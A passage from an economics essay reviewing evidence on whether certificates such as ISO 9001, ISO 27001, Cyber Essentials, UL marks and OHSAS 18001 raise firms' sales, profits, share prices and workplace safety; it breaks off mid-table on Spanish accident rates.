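The World Bank's *The Effects of Adopting International Standards on Firms' Performance*, the 2025 review of 28 studies mentioned earlier, reports gains in all 12 of its results on sales and in 13 of its 16 results on profit.

These counts don't measure the size of the gains, because the reviewers classified each study by its main conclusion. A study of two certificates can also count twice. The reviewers found no randomised trials. Most of the studies covered quality, environmental or fair trade certificates. One exception was a study of Korean food companies certified for HACCP, a system for preventing food contamination. The study found that their sales grew rapidly right after certification.

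Higher sales didn't always mean higher profits. Small and medium-sized Spanish food companies sold more after they earned ISO 14001, the environmental standard, but their profits didn't rise, probably because of the cost of certification and compliance. Li, Moffat and Kneller report in *The economic value of accredited management systems certification* that an earlier review of ISO 9001 by Manders and colleagues similarly found that certification generally went with higher revenue but didn't guarantee lower costs or better profit margins in the short run.

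### American manufacturers in the 1990s

In *The Financial Impact of ISO 9000 Certification in the United States*, Corbett, Montes-Sancho and Kirsch (2005) tracked 7,238 manufacturers listed on American stock exchanges from 1987 to 1997. (ISO 9000 is the family of standards that includes ISO 9001.) In that period, 1,103 of the firms earned their first certificate. Corbett and colleagues matched 554 of these with uncertified firms in the same industry that had similar assets and a similar return on assets, which is operating profit as a percentage of assets. They matched firms on figures from two years before certification, because firms usually spend 6 to 18 months preparing for it.

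The table shows how much better the certified firms did than their matches, counting from two years before certification.

| Measured up to | Certified firms | Extra return on assets, average | Extra sales growth, average | Extra sales growth, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year of certification | 554 | 2.1 points | 7 points | 0 points |
| One year later | 363 | 1.9 points | 9 points | 3 points |
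| Two years later | 233 | 3.2 points | 12 points | 2 points |
| Three years later | 147 | 3.9 points | 22 points | 5 points |

Certified firms started with an average return of 15.7 per cent, so an extra 3.9 points is an improvement in profitability of about a quarter. Corbett and colleagues found a clear gain by the third year with all six methods they tried for choosing comparison firms. The gain came mainly from lower production costs, which certified firms cut by about 3.3 cents per dollar of sales compared with their matches.

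The sales gain is much less certain. By the third year the average is 22 points but the median is only 5, so a few firms must have grown very fast while the typical firm gained about one point a year. The later rows cover fewer firms, because many had not been certified long enough by 1997. Corbett and colleagues call the gain temporary and only weakly significant, but the World Bank still counts the study as one of its 12 positive results.

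Matching firms on profitability can create a false gain. If an ordinary firm has one very good year, researchers may match it with a certified firm that is always that profitable. The ordinary firm's profits then return to normal, and the certified firm seems to have improved by comparison. Corbett and colleagues found signs of this when they matched on returns alone, but not when they also matched on size.

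In many cases the certified firms' returns barely rose, while those of the uncertified firms fell. Corbett and colleagues suggest that ISO 9000 helped firms maintain their profitability rather than increase it. They also doubt that a standard open to everyone could give any firm a lasting advantage.

### A signal to buyers or a better factory

In a 2006 study of American manufacturers, Terlaak and King found that firms grew faster after ISO 9000 certification. The effect was larger where buyers had many suppliers to choose from, and they found no measurable gain in operations that would explain it.

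This pattern suggests that the certificate worked as a signal. A buyer with 300 possible suppliers can't visit them all, as it could with three, so it needs a quick way to shorten the list and can start by dropping the uncertified ones. If certification had helped only by making factories run better, it's hard to see why the number of competing suppliers would matter so much.

Corbett and colleagues, by contrast, found large savings in production costs and only a weak effect on sales. Profitability had already improved by the year of certification, and in some of their comparisons it improved the year before, when firms had no certificate to show anyone. Preparing for the audit may have improved the factory, or the managers who sought certification may have been making other improvements at the time.

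Both explanations could be partly right, but only signalling requires the certificate. A firm could improve its procedures without paying an auditor, although managers may do the work only because an audit sets a deadline.

*Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) compared firms that adopted ISO 9001 with similar firms that did not, in a sample of nearly 1,000 California companies. The adopters later had higher sales, and their employment grew by about 10 percentage points more. Their total payroll rose by 17.7 per cent relative to the comparison firms, and this gap widened over the following decade.

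The certified firms were also far less likely to go out of business. Certification may have helped them survive, but a firm that is about to fail is unlikely to start a year of preparation for an audit. The sales comparison covers only firms that survived, so if the weakest uncertified firms had already closed, it would understate the certified firms' lead.

Firms outside the United States have had similar results. In *The ISO 9000 Certification*, Javorcik and Sawada combined matching with difference-in-differences to study Slovenian firms between 1987 and 2006. They found that certification raised sales, exports and employment, and that profits rose after a delay.

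Investors responded less favorably. Corbett and colleagues describe a study by Docking and Dowen in which share prices rose when small American firms announced their first ISO 9000 certificate, but didn't react when larger firms did. In Spain, one study found a rise only on the day of certification and another found no effect. The American result fits the idea that a certificate is worth most to little-known firms, since investors have plenty of other information about how well a large company is run.

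### British firms that certified later

Li and colleagues had much more data than earlier researchers. They linked British certification records to company accounts and identified 34,583 firms with ISO 9001 and 14,060 with ISO 14001, most of which also had ISO 9001. The UK Accreditation Service (UKAS), which accredits British certifiers, published the study in March 2026. UKAS benefits from good news about certificates, so the disappointing result on revenue is more believable than it would be from a critic of certification.

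Certified firms had 48 per cent more revenue than uncertified ones. After Li and colleagues adjusted for age and legal form, the gap shrank to about 12 per cent. After also adjusting for industry and region, they report a gap of 0.13 per cent. This is probably a slip for 13 per cent, because the productivity gap they report changes in the same odd way, from 8 per cent to 0.08 per cent. Either way, most of the original revenue gap came from differences in firms' characteristics, such as age and legal form.

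In a difference-in-differences analysis, firms' revenue was about 3.5 per cent lower than expected after they earned their first certificate, but this could easily be due to chance. The margin of error runs from a fall of about 10 per cent to a rise of about 4 per cent, so a large average gain is unlikely. Matching each certified firm with a nearly identical uncertified one gave similar results.

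Most of the 34,583 firms in the headline figure couldn't be used in this test, many because they had been certified before the accounts data began in 2015 and were only renewing. Of the 863,065 yearly records in the sample, 11,205 came from certified firms. The newly certified firms also tended to be small, and their accounts varied widely from year to year.

Li and colleagues give another reason why they might have missed a gain. Firms spend 12 to 24 months changing how they work before they receive a certificate, so some of the benefit may arrive early and make the "before" years look better. This explanation is reasonable for productivity but less convincing for sales won by showing customers the certificate, because those sales can't start until the firm has one.

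No industry showed a clear rise in revenue. Construction firms' revenue per worker rose by about 17 per cent after certification, but their productivity may already have been growing faster than that of other builders. In wholesale and retail, revenue seemed to fall, but the certified firms' trend had already differed from that of other firms before certification.

Results were more encouraging for firms that had been certified for years. Li and colleagues compared the revenues of firms certified by 2013 with those of firms that never certified, through Brexit, the pandemic and the rise in energy prices. Revenues followed similar paths in 2015 and 2016, but the certified firms did better from 2017. Their lead disappeared at the height of the pandemic and returned in 2022. Most of the lead came from firms with 100 or fewer employees, and firms that held only ISO 14001 had no clear lead.

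If certification caused this, it did so more by protecting firms' existing sales than by attracting new customers. A small firm with written procedures may cope better when a supplier fails or a key employee leaves, and nervous customers may prefer to stay with a firm they consider reliable.

However, two calm years are a short baseline, and firms that sought a certificate before 2013 may have been more careful in ways that their accounts don't show. Brexit and the pandemic also hit some industries much harder than others. When Li and colleagues allowed for this by comparing firms within the same industry, region, age group and legal form, certified firms were still ahead in every year, but their lead was smaller and was statistically significant in fewer years.

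### Rwanda's product mark

In *Striving for quality*, Bai, Bassi and colleagues (2026) found a large average gain in revenue after certification, which the British researchers had not found. They linked 12 years of certificates from the Rwanda Standards Board, a government body, to tax records that show what each firm sold and which businesses bought it. The most common certificate is the S-Mark, which shows that a product meets standards for safety, quality and performance, so it is much closer than ISO 9001 to an electrical safety mark on a kettle.

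Bai and colleagues compared newly certified firms with uncertified ones of similar size, industry and past growth. Two years after certification, revenue and gross profit were each about 35 per cent higher than expected, and employment was about 30 per cent higher. Revenue per worker didn't clearly change. The firms therefore seem to have grown without becoming more efficient, so the cause looks more like extra demand than the cost savings that Corbett and colleagues found.

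Product certificates produced these gains. Firms that earned only ISO management-system certificates showed no significant improvement. Bai and colleagues suggest that customers notice a product mark sooner, while better organisation may take longer to raise sales. But only 422 Rwandan firms held any of the board's certificates by 2025, and splitting them by type leaves small groups, so the study could have missed a moderate benefit from ISO certificates.

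According to the tax records, some of the extra money came from larger sales to business customers. The number of these customers didn't change, but average sales to each one were about 50 per cent higher after two years. Existing customers may have trusted the firm with larger orders, or the firm may have replaced a few small shops with a few large companies. Certified firms did seem more likely to sell to multinationals and to firms that paid high wages, although those estimates are uncertain.

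Exports began to rise at about the same time, and their share of sales increased by 5 percentage points within a year. Firms became more likely to sell to other countries in sub-Saharan Africa, but not to Europe, Asia or North America. Rwanda's neighbours in the East African Community recognise the S-Mark, so certification may have made it easier to get goods across the border as well as reassuring buyers. The evidence for exports is weaker than the evidence for revenue, because certified firms' exports were already following a different trend from other firms' exports before certification.

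Even the revenue result could have another explanation. Certified and uncertified firms had grown at similar rates beforehand, but they may have had different plans. A food company that has just ordered a second production line has a good reason to get an S-Mark, and its sales will probably rise even without it.

Bai and colleagues call their results suggestive for this reason and are preparing a randomised trial. The standards board runs a programme that trains small firms, helps them meet a standard and pays their application costs. The researchers will randomly select which eligible firms join. They will also test products from both groups in a laboratory to see whether the goods improve or buyers just trust them more. Because the programme includes training, a rise in sales would reflect the effect of the whole programme, not only the mark.

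### Certificates for the safety of workers

A workplace safety certificate protects the people who make a product, not the people who buy it, so if it increases sales, buyers must value it for some other reason. A well-known company, for example, can lose customers over an accident at a supplier's factory. Lo, Pagell and colleagues (2014), in *OHSAS 18001 Certification and Operating Performance*, note that Apple, Cisco and Tata Motors were asking their suppliers for certified safety systems.

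OHSAS 18001 was the main workplace safety standard before ISO 45001 replaced it. Lo and colleagues studied 211 listed American manufacturers that earned it between 1999 and 2011 and compared each with an average of 28 similar firms. From two years before certification to two years after, the certified firms' annual sales growth improved by 2.9 percentage points more than that of the comparison firms on average, or about 2 points more at the median. About 57 per cent of the certified firms did better than their comparison group, compared with the roughly 50 per cent expected if certification had no effect.

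The timing fits the idea that customers were responding to the certificate. Sales growth didn't pick up while firms were preparing, but rose in the year after they were certified. Profitability and productivity began to improve during the preparation. So this one certificate may have worked in both of the ways that divide the studies of ISO 9000, with better procedures raising profits first and the certificate bringing in sales later. (Whether certified workplaces have fewer injuries is a question for a later section.)

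The sample may over-represent firms that advertise their certificates. No public list of certified firms existed, so Lo and colleagues searched company websites, annual reports and news stories. A firm that earned the certificate and never mentioned it would count as uncertified. The result may therefore be a better guide to what happens when firms promote their certificates than when they don't.

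Ten years later, *The impact of ISO 45001 on firms' performance*, by Podrecca, Molinaro and colleagues, did not find the same sales result for the new standard. The study compared 157 listed companies from several countries that had announced ISO 45001 certification with similar uncertified companies. The researchers had expected the certified companies to have higher sales, but the difference was not significant. Productivity and profitability were better at the certified companies.

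One possible reason is that many of these companies had already held OHSAS 18001. Replacing an old certificate with its successor gives customers little new information, and Podrecca and colleagues found smaller effects overall at companies that had held the old one. Certificates had also become common by then, rising from about 56,000 for OHSAS 18001 in 2009 to roughly 300,000 for ISO 45001 by 2021. ISO 45001 was published in 2018, so for many companies the first years after certification were also pandemic years, when sales changed for reasons unrelated to certification.

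SA8000 covers workplace safety as well as other labour conditions, such as child labour and working hours. In 2017, Orzes and colleagues compared the accounts of certified and uncertified listed companies and found that sales and labour productivity improved after certification, but profitability did not. The buyers who care most about SA8000 are probably brands that fear a scandal in their supply chain. They may order more from certified suppliers without paying higher prices, which would raise the suppliers' sales but leave little extra profit after the cost of better conditions.

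### The advantage of being early

ISO 9000 seems to have lost its value as more firms adopted it, much like the kettle makers' certificate in the first section. Benner and Veloso found that car-parts firms that certified early improved their financial results, but those that certified after most of the industry had done so gained nothing. The World Bank describes a study by Su and colleagues in which American manufacturers became more profitable when they adopted ISO 14001 before their rivals did.

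This could explain much of the difference between the studies of sales. ISO 9000 was new to American manufacturers in the early 1990s, and certificates are still rare in Rwanda, but in Britain after 2015, tens of thousands of firms already had one. Li and colleagues describe their estimate as a lower bound that applies to late adopters.

Other explanations are possible. Buyers in poorer countries may have fewer ways to check a supplier, such as reliable courts or published accounts. The World Bank cites a study of 59 countries in which certificates raised sales growth most where institutions were weak. The first firms in an industry to adopt a new standard may also have had the most ambitious managers or the most to fix. Nobody has randomly assigned firms to certify early or late, so these explanations are hard to separate.

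Certifying late can still help a firm, even though the early advantage fades. If all of its competitors have ISO 9001, the firm might stand out for lacking it, so paying for a certificate may help it keep its existing customers even if it doesn't set the firm apart.

### How far to trust the positive results

Selection probably explains much of the gains in the weaker studies. Corbett and colleagues cite research by Heras and colleagues in Spain's Basque region, which found that profitable firms were more likely to seek ISO 9000 but didn't become more profitable as a result. Li and colleagues describe a similar result for ISO 14001. Certified firms were already ahead in profitability and sales growth before certification, and their lead didn't widen afterwards. Some researchers compare environmental certification to a luxury that successful firms buy because they can afford it.

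The better studies reduce this problem by matching firms or following them over time, and some of them still find gains.

All 12 sales studies in the World Bank's review found a gain, which is a little suspicious. Even if certification does raise sales and each study has a four-in-five chance of detecting it, all 12 would find a gain only about 7 per cent of the time. Researchers may be less likely to publish a study that finds nothing, and the reviewers gave priority to often-cited papers. The 12 can't include Podrecca and colleagues' result, which showed no gain, or the British study, which came out later. Adding those two would make the count 12 out of 14, which still favours certification but looks more like what a real and modest effect would produce.

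The accounts could also hide a benefit. Li and colleagues cite a 2012 survey in which 32 per cent of certified firms said that their customers required the certificate. Suppose a supplier's biggest customer, worth 30 per cent of its revenue, tells it to get ISO 9001 or lose the contract. The supplier certifies and its revenue stays flat. Researchers who compare it with an uncertified supplier whose revenue also stayed flat, but whose customers made no such demand, would conclude that the certificate had no effect, even though it saved the first supplier's largest contract.

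## Certificates that large buyers require

Some suppliers get certified because their biggest customer requires it and they would lose the contract otherwise. They may not care whether anyone finds the certificate persuasive. Such a contract can be worth far more than the certificate costs, but each supplier's advantage shrinks as its rivals qualify too.

### How the UL mark became hard to avoid

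Fire insurers, who had to pay for fire damage, helped fund the laboratory behind the Underwriters Laboratories (UL) safety mark. In 1893 William Merrill, a young electrical engineer, inspected electrical installations at the Chicago World's Fair. According to UL Research Institutes' *Our History*, he opened a testing laboratory the following year with two employees, $350 of equipment and modest support from two regional fire insurers' organisations. The company history *Underwriters Laboratories Inc* reports that the insurers' National Board paid for a fireproof building for the laboratory in 1903.

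Insurers had a stronger reason than shoppers to care about a lamp's wiring. A household might reasonably ignore a small chance of fire, but an insurer covering thousands of buildings could expect to pay for several fires a year. It also couldn't send an engineer to examine every lamp.

UL's label service started in 1906. UL Research Institutes' *Lessons Learned From Chicago’s Tragic Iroquois Theatre Fire* says that Merrill had noticed how easily people could sell fire-protection products that didn't work. By 1923, more than 6 million fire extinguishers carried the mark, and it now appears on more than 22 billion products a year.

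Other gatekeepers then adopted UL's standards. *Setting Safety Standards* (Cheit 1990) describes how large retailers such as J. C. Penney wrote private safety standards into their purchase orders, and how cities wrote UL standards into their building codes. People in the business told Cheit that nobody could market an electric appliance in the United States without a UL listing. Gas appliances had a similar system, with certification by the American Gas Association's laboratories. Gas utilities generally refused to install or service an appliance without that certificate, so customers who bought an uncertified stove might find nobody to connect it.

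Building inspectors have reason to want a mark, because they must decide on site whether to accept equipment that they can't take apart or test. In a guide for these officials, UL (2015) presents its mark as a tool for getting equipment accepted, and notes that model electrical, building and fire codes often require listed or labelled products. A model code has no legal force until a state or city adopts it. A standard named in the code then becomes a legal requirement, according to ULSE, the UL organisation that writes the standards.

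The same mark can therefore be voluntary on a lamp in a shop and compulsory on equipment wired into a building. In workplaces, some standards set by OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, require tested and certified equipment. Employers can meet these standards with products certified by any laboratory that OSHA recognises for the purpose, including UL and its competitor Intertek. A manufacturer that must get a mark may still be able to choose who provides it.

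Economists who favour free markets sometimes credit UL's success to its excellent reputation. Thornton does so in *The Market for Safety*, and writes that no law compels anyone to use UL. Reputation probably does explain why retailers and cities chose UL's standards, but once they had, even a manufacturer that thought little of UL needed its mark to sell through those retailers or in those cities.

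UL's charges were small compared with the sales at stake. In the 1990s, according to Thornton, a test cost from a couple of hundred dollars to several thousand, and the manufacturer paid a tiny fee for each label. It also had to let inspectors into its factory without notice, often four times a year.

### Who asks for security certificates

Business customers can't easily judge a software supplier's security, and a breach at the supplier can expose their data. Many therefore ask for one of four kinds of outside assurance.

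| Scheme | What the outside body does | Who usually asks for it |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 27001 | Audits how a firm manages information security | Large companies and public bodies in many countries |
| SOC 2 | Reports on a service provider's security controls | Companies buying online services, especially in the United States |
| Cyber Essentials | Reviews a firm's answers about five basic protections; the "Plus" level adds technical tests | The UK government for some contracts, and some private buyers |
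| FedRAMP | Assesses a cloud service against US federal security requirements | US federal agencies |

ISO 27001 is the most demanding of these for many ordinary firms. *Exploring the Adoption of the International Information Security Management System Standard* (Özmen, Heikkilä and Ojanen, 2026) reports that certification typically takes 6 to 18 months and can cost more than €50,000. The certificate usually lasts three years, with smaller audits during that time.

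Large private and public organisations often require ISO 27001 from their suppliers, but many firms operate without it. Özmen and colleagues checked the websites of 97 very large technology and media firms in Finland and found that 35 had the certificate. They also describe a German survey in which many firms had adopted the standard's practices but didn't plan to get certified. Those firms said that neither customers nor lawmakers were pressing them to.

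A SOC 2 report is, strictly speaking, an opinion rather than a certificate. An accounting firm writes it after examining the supplier's controls, and it can include a list of failures. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period of months. A customer can learn much more by reading the whole report than by only asking whether the supplier has one.

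Federal agencies generally require a cloud service to have FedRAMP authorisation before they put government data on it. Software companies don't have to sell to the government, but without authorisation they lose access to most of that market. Agencies can reuse the security work from an earlier authorisation, so one assessment can lead to several customers.

A harder certificate doesn't automatically cover the requirements of an easier one. In a British survey, 53 organisations had ISO 27001 but had never held Cyber Essentials, and 42 per cent of them said they met only some of the basic protections that Cyber Essentials requires. A supplier usually needs the specific certificate its customer asks for, even if it already has a more expensive one.

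### What British firms say about Cyber Essentials

The UK government launched Cyber Essentials in 2014 and made it compulsory for suppliers on central government contracts that involve personal information or certain technical services. The certificate covers five protections, which are firewalls, secure settings, control of user accounts, defences against malicious software and prompt security updates. Certifiers were issuing about 500 certificates a month in January 2017 and more than 3,500 a month by February 2024.

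The *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), which the UK's technology ministry (DSIT) commissioned from the research firm Pye Tait, is the fullest account of why firms get the certificate. In late 2023 the researchers surveyed 606 organisations that held it or had let it lapse, and 516 that had never had it. They also interviewed 33 from the first group.

Thirty-five per cent of the users said their main reason for first certifying was a contract requirement. DSIT's summary attributes this to government contracts, although the answer didn't specify whose contract. Another 17 per cent named a customer requirement, so just over half certified mainly because a contract or customer required it. Only 8 per cent did so mainly to attract new customers or stand out from competitors.

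On average, Cyber Essentials users said a third of the contracts they had signed in the previous year required the certificate. This is good evidence that certification gives firms access to contracts, but it doesn't show how much extra business they gained, since some may have certified only to renew contracts they already had.

Sixteen per cent of Cyber Essentials users required their own suppliers to have the certificate, including 1 per cent that were thinking of stopping. Another 33 per cent were considering a requirement, and 51 per cent were not. Sixty-one per cent of users said they were more likely to choose a certified supplier, compared with 23 per cent of organisations that had never been certified. A supplier would therefore benefit most from certification if its customers were certified too.

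Certificates can reduce the time buyers spend checking suppliers. Users estimated that they spent 264 minutes on security checks for each uncertified potential supplier and saved 58 minutes when the supplier had the basic certificate. At that rate, a buyer considering 100 suppliers would save nearly 100 hours if all of them were certified. The supplier pays for the certificate, which makes demanding one attractive to buyers. Suppliers don't always save time themselves. A large private company told the interviewers that it had never been able to skip the rest of a customer's questionnaire because it held Cyber Essentials.

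Sixty-nine per cent of users thought the certificate had made them more competitive. Some interviewees also said they had more business since certifying, but a few interviews can't show how common that was or how much the certificate contributed. The 69 per cent may include many firms that saw only a small benefit. On a similar question about the cost of cyber attacks, the 80 per cent whom DSIT counted as seeing a benefit included 26 per cent who had answered "to a limited extent".

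The method probably made the answers more favourable. The researchers relied on more than 340 certification bodies to pass the survey to their customers, and don't know how many firms received it. Happy customers were perhaps more likely to respond, and only 74 of the 606 had let their certificates lapse. The comparison group doesn't solve this problem, because the researchers didn't match its members to similar certified firms. About 6 per cent of the organisations they telephoned for that group took part.

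All of these figures are self-reported. Researchers could measure the effect on sales with a difference-in-differences analysis of company accounts, for instance by comparing suppliers that the 2014 rule covered with suppliers of similar services that it didn't.

### What share prices add

Share prices provide evidence that doesn't rely on managers' opinions. Deane, Goldberg and colleagues (2019), in *The effect of information security certification announcements on the market value*, studied 111 announcements of new ISO 27001 certificates by companies listed on American stock exchanges between 2005 and 2015. They used up to 255 trading days of earlier prices to estimate how each share normally moved with the market, and dropped 13 announcements that coincided with other important news.

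Over the day of the announcement and the day before it, the shares rose an average of 0.72 per cent more than expected. Prices didn't fall back over the next 20 trading days. The smallest third of the companies gained 1.25 per cent. The medium and large companies gained about 0.4 per cent, which could be chance.

Deane and colleagues multiply 0.72 per cent by the average company's value of $36.6 billion and get a gain of $263 million. That figure is misleading because a few giant companies pulled up the average value, and large companies gained a smaller percentage. The median company was worth $6.9 billion, so the same percentage would give it about $49 million. If the certificate caused that gain, it would still be an excellent return on something that costs around $100,000 on average.

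Malliouris and Simpson (2019), in *The stock market impact of information security investments*, measured share prices around the award of two certificates, Cyber Essentials and ISO 27001, and found a gain for one and a loss for the other. They studied 145 Cyber Essentials awards to 62 large British companies and 76 ISO 27001 awards to listed companies around the world, with the most in Australia and Japan. They took the award dates from certification records and measured share prices from three trading days before each award to two days after.

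| | Deane and colleagues, ISO 27001 | Malliouris and Simpson, Cyber Essentials | Malliouris and Simpson, ISO 27001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events studied | 111 | 145 | 76 |
| Date used | Public announcement | Award | Award |
| Trading days measured | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Average share-price effect | +0.72% | +1.06% | −1.17% |
| Average with extreme results reined in | Not calculated | +0.30% | −0.94% |
| Events with a positive effect | 62% | 55% | 30% |

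The Cyber Essentials gain depends heavily on a few large rises. When Malliouris and Simpson replaced the highest and lowest 15 per cent of results with less extreme values, the average gain fell from 1.06 to 0.30 per cent. Shares did better than expected after 55 per cent of the awards, which is not clearly different from chance. The ISO 27001 loss is more consistent.

Malliouris and Simpson suggest that investors liked Cyber Essentials because it lets a company bid for government work. Many of the companies were in industries suited to that work, with 29 awards in recruitment and employment services and 20 in aerospace and defence. ISO 27001 had 114 security controls at the time and could look like a large expense that wasn't tied to any particular contract. Investors might also suspect that a company was responding to a breach it hadn't disclosed.

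One problem with the contract explanation is that the Cyber Essentials sample includes annual renewals and certificates for subsidiaries, which should rarely surprise investors. In the worked example, a subsidiary of Capita, a British outsourcing company, renewed its certificate in December 2017, and Capita's shares gained 4.1 per cent more than expected over the six days. Other news about Capita is a more likely cause than a routine renewal, and a longer window leaves more time for such news to affect the share price.

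The dates could also explain why the two studies disagree about ISO 27001. Deane and colleagues included only announced certificates, and companies may be most eager to announce a certificate when they expect investors to welcome it. Malliouris and Simpson used directory entries, which many investors probably never saw, and 58 of the 76 ISO 27001 awards in their study went to subsidiaries. The companies in the two studies also came from different countries, where investors may think differently about security.

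Özmen and colleagues summarise two smaller studies that found no effect from ISO 27001 announcements, one of 32 American companies and the other of 25 companies in Europe and the United States. Samples this small could easily miss a gain of 0.7 per cent, since many shares move by more than that on an ordinary day. Overall, the evidence is too mixed to show that ISO 27001 reliably raises or lowers a company's value.

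The evidence of a gain is strongest for small companies. *Meta-Standards and Order-Qualifiers* (McGuire, 2005) found no overall change in the share prices of 204 firms that earned ISO 9000 certificates, but the value of the small firms rose by 0.63 to 0.85 per cent. Deane and colleagues found the same pattern, as did Docking and Dowen's earlier study of ISO 9000. One new contract also makes a bigger difference to a small firm than to a large one.

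Even a reliable rise in share prices wouldn't show that customers bought more. Investors may expect fewer breaches, cheaper insurance or better management, any of which could raise profits without extra sales. Nor would a fall show that customers didn't value the certificate. If investors had assumed that a supplier's largest contract was safe, and then learned that the supplier had to spend $500,000 on security to keep it, the shares might fall even though the certificate had saved the contract.

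Company accounts come closer to measuring what customers do. A study by Podrecca and colleagues, described by Özmen and colleagues, found that profitability and labour productivity improved at 143 American-listed firms after ISO 27001 certification. Sales also improved, particularly at international firms. But a survey of 125 certified German firms suggested that the standard had not spread far beyond information technology partly because it brought limited short-term benefits, such as extra sales.

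### What a required certificate is worth

A required certificate is worth the profit on the contracts it makes possible, minus its cost. That profit depends on how many competitors can also bid.

Suppose a hospital group offers a software contract that will earn the winner a profit of $300,000 a year. Five equally good suppliers bid, so each has a one-in-five chance of winning and an expected profit of $60,000 a year. The group then requires bidders to have a security certificate, which costs $50,000 a year.

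| Suppliers with the certificate | Chance of winning for each | Expected profit for each after paying for it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | $250,000 |
| 2 | 50% | $100,000 |
| 3 | 33% | $50,000 |
| 4 | 25% | $25,000 |
| 5 | 20% | $10,000 |

The first supplier to certify gains a lot, but the others can see this and follow. Even the fifth has a reason to certify, because it expects $10,000 with the certificate and nothing without it. When all five have the certificate, each has the same chance of winning as before and expects $50,000 less. The suppliers might recover some of that by raising their bids, in which case the hospital group pays for part of the security it demanded.

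McGuire's title uses the term "order-qualifier" for this kind of certificate. It gets a supplier onto the list of bidders, but the buyer then chooses among them on something else, such as price or a better product. A supplier that already has the certificate when the rule takes effect can have a head start, perhaps of 6 to 18 months for ISO 27001. After that, the certificate keeps the supplier on the list but doesn't improve its chance of winning the order.

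The advantage lasts longer if rivals can't profitably get certified too. If the certificate costs $100,000 and two certified suppliers each expect a $50,000 profit, a third would reduce everyone's expected profit to zero, so the market could stop at two. The hospital group would then have fewer bidders and might pay a higher price. A demanding requirement can therefore protect the suppliers who meet it from competition.

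Small suppliers are the most likely to drop out, because a certificate costs them a larger share of their revenue. The burden is smaller when more customers accept the same certificate. If ten customers offered contracts like the hospital group's and all accepted one $50,000 certificate, each of five certified suppliers would expect to earn $550,000, compared with $600,000 if no customer required it. If each customer had a different requirement, certification could cost each supplier ten times as much.

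### Just enough to pass

When buyers ask only whether a supplier has a certificate, suppliers have as little reason to exceed the standard as refrigerator makers had with Energy Star. A supplier that barely qualified may even win the contract by charging less. One complaint in the Cyber Essentials interviews was that the scheme is a box-ticking exercise for winning contracts.

A supplier can also limit what the certificate covers. An ISO 27001 certificate may apply to an entire corporation or to a single local office. A buyer who doesn't read the details could accept a certificate for an office that never handles the buyer's data. Only 18 of the 35 certified Finnish firms had put their certificates online, where potential customers could check them.

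Large buyers can raise the minimum by asking for stronger evidence. One firm that DSIT's researchers interviewed looks for at least Cyber Essentials Plus in its suppliers, because at that level an outsider tests their systems. Marl International, a lighting manufacturer, found when it assessed itself that it already met about 90 per cent of the basic requirements. The Plus assessment then revealed faults it had missed. Almost a third of the organisations certified in the year to February 2024 held both the basic and Plus certificates.

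The minimum also depends on who writes the standard. Critics have long worried that private standards require only what the least careful manufacturer will accept, and Thornton quotes the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader making this charge against UL. Manufacturers can abandon a voluntary standard they find too strict, so its writers weaken it to keep them. Cheit doubts that this happens when powerful outsiders enforce the standard. If retailers and building codes require the UL mark, a manufacturer that dislikes a stricter test can't simply leave. UL can then require more than manufacturers would have chosen, although it still has to consider cost. For space heaters, it decided that better warning labels would prevent as many fires as an expensive redesign.

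## Whether certified firms are safer

A safety certificate helps a buyer only if certified products are safer than the others. Suppose a buyer would pay $20 more for a heater she knew was safe than for one she knew was unsafe. If 80 per cent of certified heaters are safe and only 50 per cent of uncertified ones are, choosing a certified heater raises her chance of getting a safe one by 30 percentage points, so the certificate is worth $6 to her.

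Buyers rarely know these shares, so they may keep trusting a useless certificate until a scandal exposes it. The scandal then also hurts the careful firms that hold the certificate, because buyers can't tell them from the careless ones. Whole industries have this problem. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that an accident at one American chemical company harmed other chemical companies. Chris Jahn, who runs the industry's trade association, told 3E, a chemical-compliance company, that an incident at any firm, member or not, "gives us a black eye".

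Certified firms may be safer because safer firms apply or because certification makes firms safer. A buyer gets a safer supplier either way, but the difference matters to anyone who hopes certification will prevent accidents.

### Injuries at certified workplaces

OHSAS 18001, the workplace safety standard that came before ISO 45001, required firms to follow certain procedures but didn't set a maximum injury rate. Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, tested whether certified American workplaces were safer. They combined certification records for 1995 to 2016 from some of the world's largest certifiers with injury figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics.

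Workplaces with fewer injuries were more likely to get certified. According to Bureau Veritas' *Harvard study shows health & safety management systems make for a safer workplace* (2022), each extra case of injury or illness was associated with a 21 per cent lower probability of certification in the next two years. For cases serious enough to keep somebody off work, the probability was 36 per cent lower.

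Injuries fell further after certification. The researchers matched each certified workplace with a similar uncertified one and compared their records for several years before and after certification. They estimated that certification reduced injury and illness cases by 20 per cent, and cases that led to a job transfer or restricted duties by 24 per cent.

This is good evidence, though employers report their own injuries to the government survey, and certification may change how carefully they keep records. The sample was also fairly small, with roughly 300 certified workplaces according to BSI's *Management standards and certification proven to significantly increase performance throughout an organisation*. BSI and Bureau Veritas both sell certification, and the claim in BSI's title is much broader than a study of injuries can support.

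Lo and colleagues, whose sales results are described above, also found that safety improved at publicly listed American manufacturers after certification. The gains were larger at firms with complex, tightly linked operations, where one fault can quickly cause another.

Danish researchers found the same difference between certified and uncertified workplaces, but no improvement after certification. *Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues, 2024) used an insurance register to compare 805 certified workplaces with 12,297 similar uncertified ones. The risk of a severe accident was already 14 per cent lower at the certified workplaces two years before certification, and it was 15 per cent lower three years after. The rate of all reportable accidents did not fall relative to the uncertified workplaces either.

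Some of the early advantage could have come from preparing for the audit. The study could also have missed a modest later improvement, because the margin of error around the 15 per cent runs from 3 to 25 per cent. Uhrenholdt Madsen, Vester Thorsen and colleagues (2022) surveyed 4,202 Danish workplaces and found that certified ones reported more safety work, in both formal procedures and practical measures. A Danish buyer could therefore use the certificate to find a safer supplier even if the certificate itself prevented no accidents.

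### Dangerous industries certify more

The Spanish evidence is less favourable. Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and colleagues (2019), in *OHSAS 18001 certification and work accidents*, analysed a government survey of 5,147 firms, 1,898 of them certified. They concluded that certification was only loosely related to safety.

| Accidents per 1,000 employees | Certified firms | Uncertified firms |
|---|---|---|
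| Minor, all industries | 54.3 | 62.4 |
| Serious, all industries | 0.80 | 1.27 |
| Fatal, all industries | 0.59 | 0.05 |
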